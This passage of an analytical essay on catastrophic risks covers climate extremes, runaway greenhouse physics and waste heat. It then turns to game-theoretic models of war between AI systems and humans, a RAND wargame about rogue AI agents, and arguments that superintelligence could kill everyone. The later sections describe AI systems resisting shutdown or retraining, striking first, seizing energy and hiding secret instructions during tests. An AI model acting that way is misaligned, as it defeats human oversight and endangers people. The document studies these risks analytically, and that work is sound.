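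In the model, technology affects neither the stock nor the hazard, so a society that keeps 90% of its technology recovers no sooner than one that keeps 20%. The team sensibly recommends "recovery kits" of essential knowledge, and mentions the Svalbard seed vault, which holds over a million samples. But the simulations can't show whether saving knowledge would help people rebuild.

They also cannot test the "one chance" argument, because recovery follows every collapse automatically and returns the same share of resources each time. In "Big Brother is Watching", an authoritarian future, the stock starts at 400, and 60 units come back after each of nearly ten collapses. Together these refills exceed the original stock, which would not happen with coal. Rodriguez thinks the remaining natural resources might be enough to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less sure they would be enough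 to rebuild many times. To test Hoyle's claim, a model would need a fuel supply that shrinks with every recovery and some chance that a recovery fails.

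## A planet too hot or too damaged to live on

People can rebuild after a collapse only if the planet still supports them, and a much hotter planet might not. The air outdoors could become too hot and humid for the human body to tolerate. Widespread farming failures could leave billions of people without enough food. In the extreme case, the oceans would evaporate and nearly all life would end. These outcomes would require very different amounts of warming. The world is now about 1.4°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century.

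### Heat the body cannot bear

A resting adult produces about 100 watts of heat and has to get rid of it. In hot weather, evaporating sweat removes most of it. Sweat evaporates slowly in humid air, so air temperature alone is a poor guide to the danger. Scientists therefore use the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth in moving air and the lowest temperature that evaporation can produce. Air at 45°C has a wet-bulb temperature of about 21°C at 10% relative humidity and about 35°C at 50%.

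Human skin is about 35°C in hot conditions. When the wet-bulb temperature reaches that level, the body cannot lose heat, even in the shade with a fan and plenty of water. In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed 35°C as the limit of human adaptation, because several hours of it would kill even a healthy person. They calculated that some regions would begin to have long spells above this limit after about 7°C of global warming. According to Balbi and Lingam's summary of the result in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), 12°C of warming could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals, including humans.

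Later trials on people found lower limits. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University had young, healthy volunteers do light activity in a heated chamber, and raised the heat or humidity until their body temperature began to climb steadily. In humid air this happened at a wet-bulb temperature of 30°C to 31°C. In hot, dry air it happened at 25°C to 28°C, because people cannot sweat fast enough to cool themselves as much as the dry air would allow. At these limits the body can no longer keep its temperature stable, though death would take longer. Older people probably reach that point at lower temperatures, so dangerous heat should become common well before 7°C of warming.

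### A climate that cannot feed billions

Harvests could fail at much lower temperatures than these. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that scientists have neglected such worst cases. The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, devote too little space to warming of 3°C or more, given its likelihood. The paper gives several reasons. Researchers study warming of 1.5°C and 2°C because governments have set those as targets. Scientists don't like to sound alarmist, and the knock-on effects of extreme warming are hard to model.

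One reason to study the extremes is that nobody knows exactly how sensitive the climate is. Climate sensitivity, S, is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide (CO₂). The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, and Kemp and colleagues cite an 18% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C. If C is the concentration of CO₂ in parts per million (ppm) and 280 ppm is the level before industry, then

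eventual warming = S × log₂(C/280).

At 1,300 ppm, about three times today's level, the warming would be 6.6°C if S is 3°C and 10°C if S is 4.5°C.

Losing clouds could add much more warming. Low sheets of stratocumulus cloud cover large areas of the subtropical oceans and reflect sunlight. They last because their tops lose heat to space, which stirs the air below and draws up moisture from the sea. Greenhouse gases weaken this cooling. In 2019 Tapio Schneider and two colleagues simulated a small patch of such cloud and found that it broke up at about 1,300 ppm of CO₂. They estimated that the loss of these clouds would warm the world by a further 8°C. Added to the 6.6°C above, that makes almost 15°C, more than enough for the widespread lethal heat that Sherwood and Huber described. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, Schneider's group acknowledges substantial uncertainties. One of the largest is presumably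 whether results from one small patch apply to the whole planet.

Kemp and colleagues say CO₂ could approach this level by the end of the century. That would take very high emissions or large natural releases, such as those from thawing permafrost. At the recent rise of roughly 3 ppm a year, reaching this level would take nearly three centuries.

Current projections for 2100 are far lower. In 2022 Kemp and colleagues wrote that the world was on course for between 2.1°C and 3.9°C of warming, or about 2.4°C if governments kept all their promises for 2030. The UN Environment Programme's 2025 estimate for existing policies was 2.8°C. Warming could continue after 2100, and it could exceed these central estimates if the climate is more sensitive than they assume.

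Even 4°C of warming could do great harm to farming. In the four largest maize-growing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production rises from 7% at 2°C to 86% at 4°C. A loss of about 7% of crop calories was enough to cause famine in the smallest of the Rutgers nuclear wars. The comparison is rough because maize is only one crop, and farmers facing gradual warming would have decades to change crops or move to cooler land. But the soot from a war would clear within about a decade, while the warming would last for many centuries.

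Heat would also make some populated regions very hard to live in. About 30 million people now live where the annual average temperature is above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. Kemp and colleagues project that if emissions and population growth are fairly high, around 2 billion people would live in such places by 2070. Air conditioning would protect many of them, but only while the power stayed on, and a cyclone could knock it out just before a heatwave.

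### Whether warming could kill everyone

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. MacAskill draws on research by John Halstead, who reviewed the climate evidence in detail in 2022. One of Ord's reasons is that even with far more warming than anyone projects for this century, some coasts and highlands would not reach a lethal combination of heat and humidity.

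The same conclusion holds for food. If warming destroyed 99% of the world's farm production, the remaining 1% could still feed about 80 million people. Those people would need to live near the remaining farmland or move there, but they would have decades to do so, rather than the months a nuclear winter would allow.

Kemp and colleagues call something an "extinction threat" if it is a plausible and significant contributor to the total risk of extinction, even if it could not kill everyone on its own. Climate change might qualify by helping to cause wars, by making several food and financial systems fail together, or by hindering recovery from another disaster. Their threshold for a global catastrophe is the loss of a quarter of the world's population, which would leave 6 billion people alive.

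Both sides could be right. The case against direct extinction seems strong for any warming now projected. It is much harder to say how much climate change adds to other risks, and Kemp and colleagues mostly propose research on that question rather than answer it. Their best example may be spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. If a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, the warming it had prevented would arrive abruptly, when people were least able to cope.

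### What it would take to lose the oceans

In 2009 the climate scientist James Hansen wrote that burning all the world's coal, oil, gas, tar sands and tar shale would certainly make Earth like Venus, which is hot enough to melt lead and has almost no water. Scientists think Venus went through a runaway greenhouse, in which warming adds water vapour to the air and the vapour causes more warming, until the oceans evaporate.

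The Earth absorbs energy from sunlight and radiates the same amount back to space as infrared. If the surface warms, it normally radiates more, which restores the balance. Warming also adds water vapour, a greenhouse gas that makes the warming larger, but under present conditions the extra radiation is still enough to stabilise the temperature. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, explain how this stabilising process could fail.

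In a very hot, wet atmosphere, water vapour blocks almost all the infrared radiation from the ground, so only the upper air can radiate to space. The temperature there depends on how water condenses, and it stays almost the same however hot the ground becomes. This limits how fast the planet can lose heat. If it absorbs sunlight faster than this limit, the oceans evaporate completely and the surface keeps warming until it reaches about 1,100°C, when it gives off shorter wavelengths that can escape through the vapour.

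Goldblatt and Watson put the ceiling at around 300 watts per square metre, while the Earth absorbs about 240. Adding CO₂ makes the surface hotter, but the planet still has to radiate only about 240 watts per square metre, so CO₂ alone does not push it over the ceiling.

Warming could also darken the planet, so that it absorbed more sunlight. Goldblatt and Watson calculated that absorbed sunlight would have to rise by 45 watts per square metre to reach a lower ceiling of 285 watts. Removing all low cloud would add about 25 watts and replacing all land with darker ocean would add 5, so even both together would fall short.

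A year later, Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues (2013) repeated the calculation in *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates*, using better data on how water vapour absorbs light, and found a smaller margin. They lowered the ceiling to 282 watts and calculated that a cloudless atmosphere of steam would absorb 294 watts of sunlight, up from an earlier estimate of 222. An Earth already covered in steam could therefore stay that way under today's Sun. The present climate is also stable, because of clouds and dry air that lets heat escape.

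An energy barrier separates the two climates. If the Earth warms a little from its present state, it radiates more energy than it absorbs and cools again. Goldblatt and colleagues estimated that this excess would reach at most 24 watts per square metre with pre-industrial greenhouse gases, and 18 watts in 2100 if emissions are very high. The maximum fell to 8 watts in a more extreme case, and the excess disappeared at 30,000 ppm of CO₂, about 70 times today's level.

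Goldblatt's group still thinks foreseeable emissions are too small to cause a runaway greenhouse effect, and its best evidence is the Eocene, which began about 56 million years ago. The atmosphere then held a few thousand ppm of CO₂ and the world was about 10°C warmer than now, but the oceans remained. The Sun was about 1% dimmer, so the comparison is close but not exact. Three-dimensional climate models are also more reassuring than the single column of air that the group simulated. *Abrupt climate transition of icy worlds* (2018) cites one in which the runaway begins at about 1,500 watts per square metre of incoming sunlight, roughly 10% more than the Earth receives. The Sun is slowly brightening and will probably cause a runaway in 1.5 to 2 billion years.

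Hansen's warning makes more sense if it refers to a "moist greenhouse", a stable climate in which the oceans remain but large amounts of vapour reach the stratosphere. Balbi and Lingam put its usual threshold at an average surface temperature near 57°C, which would be deadly almost everywhere. Goldblatt and Watson cite an estimate that this would take over 10,000 ppm of CO₂, probably more than people could produce by burning all conventional fossil fuels. They don't rule it out, because nobody knows how clouds would behave in such a hot climate, or exactly how much fossil fuel exists. Deliberately releasing much stronger greenhouse gases would be a separate danger.

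### Heat from the energy people use

Energy use would still warm the planet if carbon emissions ended, because nearly all the energy people use eventually turns into heat, whether it comes from coal or from a nuclear reactor. At present this waste heat averages only 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7. But if energy use kept growing by a fixed percentage each year, waste heat would eventually become a large source of warming.

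Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grows from P₀ to P at a yearly rate a, the time this takes in years is

t = ln(P/P₀) / ln(1 + a).

One per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs is 1,220 terawatts, or 61 times humanity's present energy use. If energy use grew 1% a year, it would reach that level in about 410 years.

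Balbi and Lingam also give a formula for the resulting warming. If f is waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight, and T₀ is the present average temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C), then

warming = T₀ × [(1 + f)^(1/4) − 1].

The fourth root appears because a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. The table gives the results of both formulas for several levels of warming.

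| Warming from waste heat | Possible effect | Share of absorbed sunlight | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7°C | About half of the warming so far | 1% | 410 | 210 |
| 6°C | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 9% | 630 | 320 |
| 12°C | Large regions too hot for humans | 18% | 700 | 350 |
| 42°C | Moist greenhouse | 72% | 840 | 420 |

Balbi and Lingam likewise find that a planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years at 1% growth.

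The warming figures are probably too low because the formula leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. Doubling CO₂ traps about 4 watts per square metre, and the IPCC expects it to warm the world by 3°C. At the same ratio, extra heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight, or about 2.4 watts per square metre, would cause nearly 2°C of warming. With 1% growth, each date in the table would then come about a century earlier.

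The assumption of steady growth is much less certain than the physics. In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned that the heat from human energy use would rival the energy from the Sun in less than two hundred years if energy use kept growing at the same rate. Growth has slowed since then. It has averaged about 2% a year since 1800, but nothing guarantees another four centuries of even 1%, especially if the world's population peaks this century, as many demographers expect.

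People could also switch to wind, water or solar power. Wind and water power use energy that would have turned into heat anyway. Solar panels mostly do the same, but they add some heat when they are darker than the ground they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that ideal panels would cause about 30% as much warming as reactors producing the same power. At 1% growth, using such panels instead of reactors would delay the dates in the table by about 120 years. A civilization could gain more time by reflecting some sunlight back to space or by moving its industry off the planet.

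In Balbi and Lingam's account, a civilization that never stops growing drives itself extinct. Collapse seems more likely than extinction, because waste heat stops when the machines do, whereas CO₂ stays in the air for centuries after emissions end. If a civilization overheated its planet with waste heat and its industry collapsed, the heating would stop and the planet would cool while some people were still alive. This would not protect people if machines could keep the industry running without them.

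### Lost species and chemical pollution

Warming also causes species loss, as do farming, hunting and pollution. People depend on other species to pollinate crops, renew soil and clean water, so losing many of them would do great harm. ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza, who in 2018 reported "growing scepticism" about the evidence that such losses threaten human existence. They argued that civilization would survive unless something very unlikely happened, such as the loss of 90% of biodiversity.

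Part of the explanation is that a few hardy species provide most of our food. Wheat, rice and maize, for example, don't need insects to pollinate them. Farmers can also replace some of nature's services by adding fertilizer or pollinating fruit trees by hand. The added expense would hurt poorer people most, and some of them would starve, but their deaths alone would not lead to extinction.

The main weakness in this argument is that species depend on each other. Balbi and Lingam cite a 2018 simulation by Giovanni Strona and Corey Bradshaw in which predators die out after their prey, and rapid warming of about 6°C is enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. Sherwood and Huber expected most populated regions to become too hot at twice that warming. A loss of 90% may therefore be more likely than it sounds if the climate is very sensitive. Ord cautiously treats environmental damage as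 a possible source of threats that nobody has identified yet.

Chemical pollution could threaten the species by preventing births. Some researchers have linked falling fertility to endocrine disruptors, chemicals in plastics and pesticides that interfere with hormones. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it is premature to call them an extinction threat. One reason to agree is that the decline would be slow. If women had only one child each on average, the population would roughly halve every generation and take about 21 generations, or some 600 years, to fall from 8 billion to 5,000. A pollutant would have to keep reaching almost everyone throughout that time, long after the factories that made it had closed and while people could see the decline and look for the cause.

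### A planet and its civilization in the same equations

Climate models usually take human emissions as given, although a badly damaged climate would reduce the number of people producing them. *The Anthropocene Generalized* (Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2018) models this feedback with equations meant to apply to any civilization, including ones around other stars. The population grows by using energy, energy use changes the planet, and the changed planet slows the population's growth or kills people.

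Frank's group tried three versions of the model. The first has one source of energy, the second adds another that does less harm, and the third allows runaway climate change. In some runs the population settled smoothly at a stable level. In others it overshot and part of it died off, and in the worst runs it fell almost to zero. Some populations switched to the cleaner source but collapsed anyway because they switched too late.

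A follow-up draft by Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2020), *Anthropocene-Generalized*, applies the approach to Earth. The population N changes each year by births minus deaths, where

births = A₀N × [1 + (P − P₀)/ΔP], up to a maximum of B₀N_max

deaths = B₀N × [1 + ((T − T₀)/ΔT)²]

yearly rise in P = C × N.

Here P is the amount of CO₂ in the air and T is the temperature, with P₀ and T₀ as their starting values. A₀ and B₀ are the starting birth and death rates. More CO₂ means people have used more energy, which raises the birth rate until it reaches the maximum. Warming raises the death rate, which doubles when the temperature has risen by ΔT. Each person adds C to the CO₂ every year.

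For Earth, the draft starts in 1820 and sets ΔT at 5°C and N_max at 10 billion people. That many people would add 2.75 ppm of CO₂ a year, close to the actual rate in recent years. Given the draft's figure for how strongly CO₂ warms the planet, they would take about two centuries to warm it by 5°C.

In this version everyone keeps emitting and nothing removes CO₂ from the air. These assumptions make total collapse inevitable, because the temperature rises until nobody is left. The group set a minimum of 1 million people in its program to avoid absurdly small populations. In *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"* (2021), Savitch, Frank and colleagues later found that climate damage cut off growth for a significant share of the starting conditions they tried. That share depends on the settings they chose, and nobody knows how common such conditions are on real planets.

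If people stop emitting, however, C is zero, the temperature stays constant, and the population settles at N_max divided by 1 + ((T − T₀)/ΔT)². If emissions ended after 2.5°C of warming, the planet would support 8 billion people instead of 10 billion. If they ended after 5°C, it would support 5 billion.

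## Why AI systems and humans might go to war

AI systems and humans might one day fight a war over the world's resources. Most conflicts never turn violent, because fighting destroys much of what the two sides want. But in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies research on the causes of human wars to this case and concludes that AI systems and humans might well fail to reach a settlement, even if both acted rationally.

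### Three assumptions

Goldstein considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He assumes that its goals conflict with human goals, that it can reason strategically, and that it has roughly human-level power.

An AI system's goals could conflict with people's because developers shape them only indirectly, by rewarding certain behaviour in training. The system may learn a goal that earns the reward but differs from what the developers wanted. Even systems with harmless goals might compete with people for money, computing power and freedom, because these help with almost any goal.

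Strategic reasoning means predicting what others will do and planning for it. A system that could do this might predict that people will switch it off, and it might act first to stop them. AI systems with human-level power could do serious harm, for example with cyberattacks or drones, but they could not be sure of winning a war.

Critics have objected that neither AI systems nor humans would act as a single side. Goldstein answers that AI systems could organise gradually. They might begin with strikes against the companies that use their labour, then pool money in digital currencies and make decisions through online polls. They could also fight as a loosely organised group within one country, as rebels do in civil wars. This explains how AI systems might unite, but humans could still be divided, and some might side with the AI systems.

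### How bargaining should prevent war

Goldstein uses a model that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Two sides dispute a fixed total, which they can divide peacefully or fight over. Because fighting destroys part of it, some peaceful division should leave both sides better off than a war would.

Suppose humans and the AI side are dividing something worth 1 in total. In a war, the AI side would have a 0.6 probability of winning all of it, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting, whoever won. On average, the AI side would get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and humans would get 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Humans should therefore accept any peaceful share above 0.3, which leaves up to 0.7 for the AI side. Any division that gives the AI side between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both sides than fighting.

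These divisions make up the bargaining range. If p is the AI side's chance of winning, and c_A and c_H are the costs of war to the AI side and to humans, then the AI side's share can be anything

from p − c_A to p + c_H.

The width of the range equals the combined losses from the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. In Goldstein's version, war destroys a fixed fraction of the total and the winner takes the rest. If war destroyed a fifth, the range in this example would run from 0.48 to 0.68, which is just as wide.

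The model predicts peace only if the two sides agree about who would probably win and can trust each other to keep a deal.

### Misjudged strength

Suppose the AI side now puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while humans still put the AI side's chance at 0.6. The AI side expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, so it wants more than 0.7. Humans expect 0.3 from fighting, so they will concede less than 0.7. No division gives both sides more than they expect from war. If the AI side got exactly 0.7, neither side would care whether it fought. If either side were any more optimistic, no division would give both even as much as they expect from war.

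Goldstein gives several reasons to expect AI systems and humans to disagree about who would win a war. Human armies can study each other's past wars and weapons, but nobody has fought a war against AI. Developers measure AI systems with tests, but a test score cannot be converted into a chance of winning a war. Developers also cannot fully explain how their systems reach decisions, and the systems sometimes behave unexpectedly in new situations. Some weapons would affect only one side, such as a virus that kills people but does not damage software.

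Uncertainty alone would not cause a war if both sides were uncertain in the same way. But Goldstein thinks humans and AI systems may interpret the same evidence very differently. People who see AI as an obedient tool may assume they are certain to win. Both sides would also have a reason to bluff.

War could break out even if one side accurately estimated its chances of winning, because an overconfident opponent could still refuse every reasonable offer. An AI system might also be unable to prove its strength without losing it. If it revealed a flaw in the software that runs the power grid, for example, engineers would fix the flaw.

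### Fast shifts in power

War can also break out when both sides know exactly how strong they are. Suppose they have to divide resources worth 1 now and another 1 later, and the winner of a war now would take both amounts. The AI side has a 0.2 chance of winning now but will have a 0.9 chance later. Each side still loses 0.1 by fighting.

If humans fight now, they can expect 0.8 of both totals, or 1.6, minus the 0.1 they lose by fighting, which leaves 1.5. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 now, even if the AI side gives up everything, and at most 0.2 later, because the AI side will then insist on at least 0.8. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to them, so they do better by attacking.

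Both sides would do better than in a war if the AI side took only 0.4 across the two rounds. Humans would get 1.6 instead of 1.5, and the AI side would get 0.4 instead of 0.3. But nobody could make the AI side keep that promise once it was stronger, which political scientists call a commitment problem. A deal would be possible with a smaller shift in power. If the AI side's chance of winning rose only to 0.4, peace could be worth up to 1.7 to humans, more than the 1.5 they would get from war.

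Governments have attacked rivals to stop them from becoming stronger. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons, and some historians think Germany fought in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing strength. Goldstein expects AI to grow stronger much faster than any country has. AI systems improve as developers give them more data and computing power, and some abilities appear suddenly. AI could also help build better AI, so each improvement would speed up the next.

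A deal that itself shifts power is especially hard to agree on. Humans might want AI systems to accept an off switch, for instance. A system that accepted one would from then on have less power to make humans keep their side of the bargain. Goldstein sees the same problem in any deal that lets AI systems improve themselves, because even limited improvement would make them somewhat stronger.

### No shared limits on the fighting

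Enemies often limit a war without discussing it. In the Korean War, the United States and China fought each other in Korea but not in their own countries. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that such limits depend on what he called focal points, obvious stopping places that both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons.

In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Limiting the war is the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to do the same.

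Mutual restraint in war also requires each side to have something that the other could choose not to attack. An army may leave enemy cities alone so that the enemy will not attack the cities on its side. AI systems might have no cities, and no civilians either if every system could fight. Their data centres may be inside human cities, where people could hardly attack them without killing other people. A ban on biological weapons would protect only humans.

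A lack of limits on fighting better explains how a war could become total than why it would start. In the bargaining model, it should make war less likely to begin, because both sides would expect to lose more by fighting. If each side expected to lose 0.3 instead of 0.1, the range of settlements that both prefer to war in the first example would widen to between 0.3 and 0.9. But if a war did begin, there would be less to stop it from escalating.

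### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein proposes remedies for each of these problems. Better tests of AI capabilities, war games, and research into how AI systems reach decisions would help the two sides agree on how strong each is. Governments could limit how fast AI improves and prevent AI systems from improving other AI systems. Humans could also separate civilian from military AI, or publish a "price list" that matched each human city with a computing cluster. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed such lists in 1955. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that a war could be fought over its borders.

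Other proposals would make peace more attractive or rebellion harder. Trade would give both sides more to lose from war. AI systems could become citizens of democracies or form a democratic state, since democracies rarely fight each other. Developers could build systems that think in very different ways, which would make it harder for them to unite.

Some of these ideas conflict. Goldstein wants AI systems to reason like humans so that the two sides can agree about their chances, but this might also make it easier for the systems to cooperate with each other. A territory for AI systems would provide a clear border but also give them a base. Limits on AI progress seem the most promising remedy, because governments could impose them before any AI system was strong enough to resist. Once one was, the limits would become one of the disputes over power that are hardest to settle.

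### The attack-or-ignore game

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law makes war between humans and AI systems more likely. An AI system is its owner's property, so a company may delete or retrain it at will. If the system shares only 40% of the company's goals, the company has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80%. The first system has just as good a reason to resist, and the authorities would support the company.

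They model this as a game in which each side can either attack the other or ignore it.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, attacking yields 1,000 instead of nothing, and if the other side stays peaceful, it yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

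In this game, humans attack by shutting down, retraining or completely controlling AI systems. AI systems attack by permanently preventing humans from pursuing their goals. Extermination is only one way to do that, and an attack by either side need not kill anyone. The game therefore explains a struggle for control better than it explains human extinction.

The payoffs are also invented, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that different ones could produce a different game, such as one in which each side attacks only because it fears the other will. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

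### Contracts as a way out

Threats of punishment would not deter AI systems that already expected humans to shut them down. A legal right not to be deleted might not help much either. Honouring it would cost humans money, so AI systems would doubt that humans would keep honouring it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, all of which companies already have.

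An AI system could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because the courts would be gone if the AI system broke it. Both sides can also benefit from small deals again and again. In the model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 that a successful surprise attack would bring.

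Each side then does best by keeping the peace if it expects the other to do the same, but it still does better by attacking if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant these rights early, before AI systems become dangerous, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, researchers gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and those people became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany fought each other in the First World War despite being major trading partners. None of these cases involved a side whose strength was growing as fast as an AI's strength might grow.

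### Objections to the case for AI rights

The simple version of the model ignores the possibility that trade will end. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If every trade had a 0.1% chance of being the last, each side could expect about 1,000 trades and a total gain of 3,000, which is less than it would get from a surprise attack. With these payoffs, the chance would have to be below 0.06% for trading to be worth more than attacking.

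The model also keeps the reward for attacking at 5,000 even after trade has made both sides richer. A real AI system could trade until it was strong enough to win easily, then attack and gain more in total. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems might use their earnings to become more dangerous. They would forbid AI systems to buy weapons or improve themselves without human oversight, and would not give them a right to privacy or to copy themselves freely.

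They also reply that war would be practically certain without these rights, so at worst the rights would delay it. But they acknowledge that a delay could make the war much harder for humans to win. Their claim that war is otherwise practically certain also depends on the payoffs they chose, so it is weak support for such a large change in the law.

For trade to keep the peace in the long run, humans must have something to sell. They could still have something to sell even if AI systems were better at every task. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might pay an accountant $300 to prepare her tax return, even if she could do it herself in half an hour, because that half hour is worth $500 to her. An AI system might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for more valuable work.

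This argument fails if humans and AI systems need the same scarce resource. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI system short of energy might do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

### When one side is far stronger

Goldstein leaves out AI systems that are far more powerful than humans, a case he compares to people stepping on ant-hills, where the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. If an AI side had a 0.99 chance of winning a war and fighting would reduce its payoff by only 0.001, it would insist on at least 0.989 of the total. Humans could keep about 1% at most, and the AI side would have almost nothing to gain from peace.

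Some critics think this is the more realistic case, and that it would resemble a natural disaster more than a war because negotiation would be impossible. Humans would indeed have little to offer in a negotiation, but an AI system, unlike a hurricane, could respond to their defences by finding a way around them.

The bargaining model is therefore useful only while AI systems remain near human strength. Goldstein describes this range of capabilities as wide, but his argument about sudden improvement suggests that AI systems could pass through it quickly. Humans might keep some bargaining power for longer if they could destroy something that AI systems need. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency.

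### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

Humans can bargain only if they know who their opponent is. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which they did not know this. RAND, an American research organisation, ran the two-hour exercise, called "Robot Insurgency", four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. The 50 players included 17 current or former US officials, and most of the others were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. They played senior members of the National Security Council and had to advise the president.

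In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people died in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer networks worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

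The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so wrongly blaming China for a rogue AI's attack could have started a war with the country whose help the United States most needed.

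Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting essential infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over. But many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once AI agents had spread so widely.

The exercise does not show how likely such an attack is, and RAND deliberately made the attacker hard to identify. But real attackers can also be hard to identify. After AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to find that the agents were probably its own, according to its report on the incident.

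Even when the players learned that they were facing an AI, they could not bargain with it, because the agents never communicated and the players did not know the agents' goals. Several of the causes of war in Goldstein's account apply only if the two sides can make each other offers, which the humans in this scenario could not do.

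## Whether AI could kill everyone

Humanity could lose a war against AI systems and still survive as a species. To cause extinction, the AI systems would have to find and kill the last few thousand people, including those on remote islands, and would need some reason to do so. The best-known pessimists base their argument on systems far more capable than any person, and even they don't claim that present systems could kill everyone.

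Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put that argument to a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. They describe artificial superintelligence as "smarter than humanity collectively" and write that if anyone builds it with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the book and disputes much of it. MIRI's essay *The Problem* makes a similar case to the book's.

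### Why trained goals may differ from intended ones

Engineers train a language model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They start with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training program changes these little by little until the model does better at its tasks. The finished weights determine what the model does, but nobody can read them and work out how it will behave in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

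Training for success also tends to produce goal-directed behaviour, which need not involve any feelings. The chess program Stockfish protects its queen, changes its plans when an opponent blocks them and keeps steering towards a win. Companies want AI agents to pursue long projects with the same persistence, which requires getting around obstacles, and MIRI points out that these could include people. People could stop an agent from reaching its goal by shutting it down or giving it a different one, and the agent might compete with them for resources, as Goldstein also expects.

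The goal may not be the one the developers wanted. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, and people inherited a taste for sugar and fat because it helped their ancestors eat well enough to do so. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. A model that developers reward for being helpful might likewise acquire a goal that leads to helpful behaviour during training but to something quite different once it has new options. MIRI thinks developers cannot yet reliably give a system any particular goal, even a badly chosen one.

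Tests might not reveal the problem, because a system that predicted that bad behaviour would lead to retraining could behave well until it no longer had to. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model with secret instructions. According to MIRI, it hid them during tests and made clumsy calculations about when to lie. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment, the work of giving an AI the intended goals, to building a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on Earth, but some defects appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it to repair it.

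### Why a far more capable system might win

The switches in a computer chip work at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. MIRI imagines a superintelligence as at least the equal of a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people. In one week they would do about 190 years' worth of thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if this thinking produced new weapons, humans would be like a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

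Research also requires experiments, however, and faster thinking does not make a cell culture grow faster. If w is the share of research time that nobody can speed up, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/10,000).

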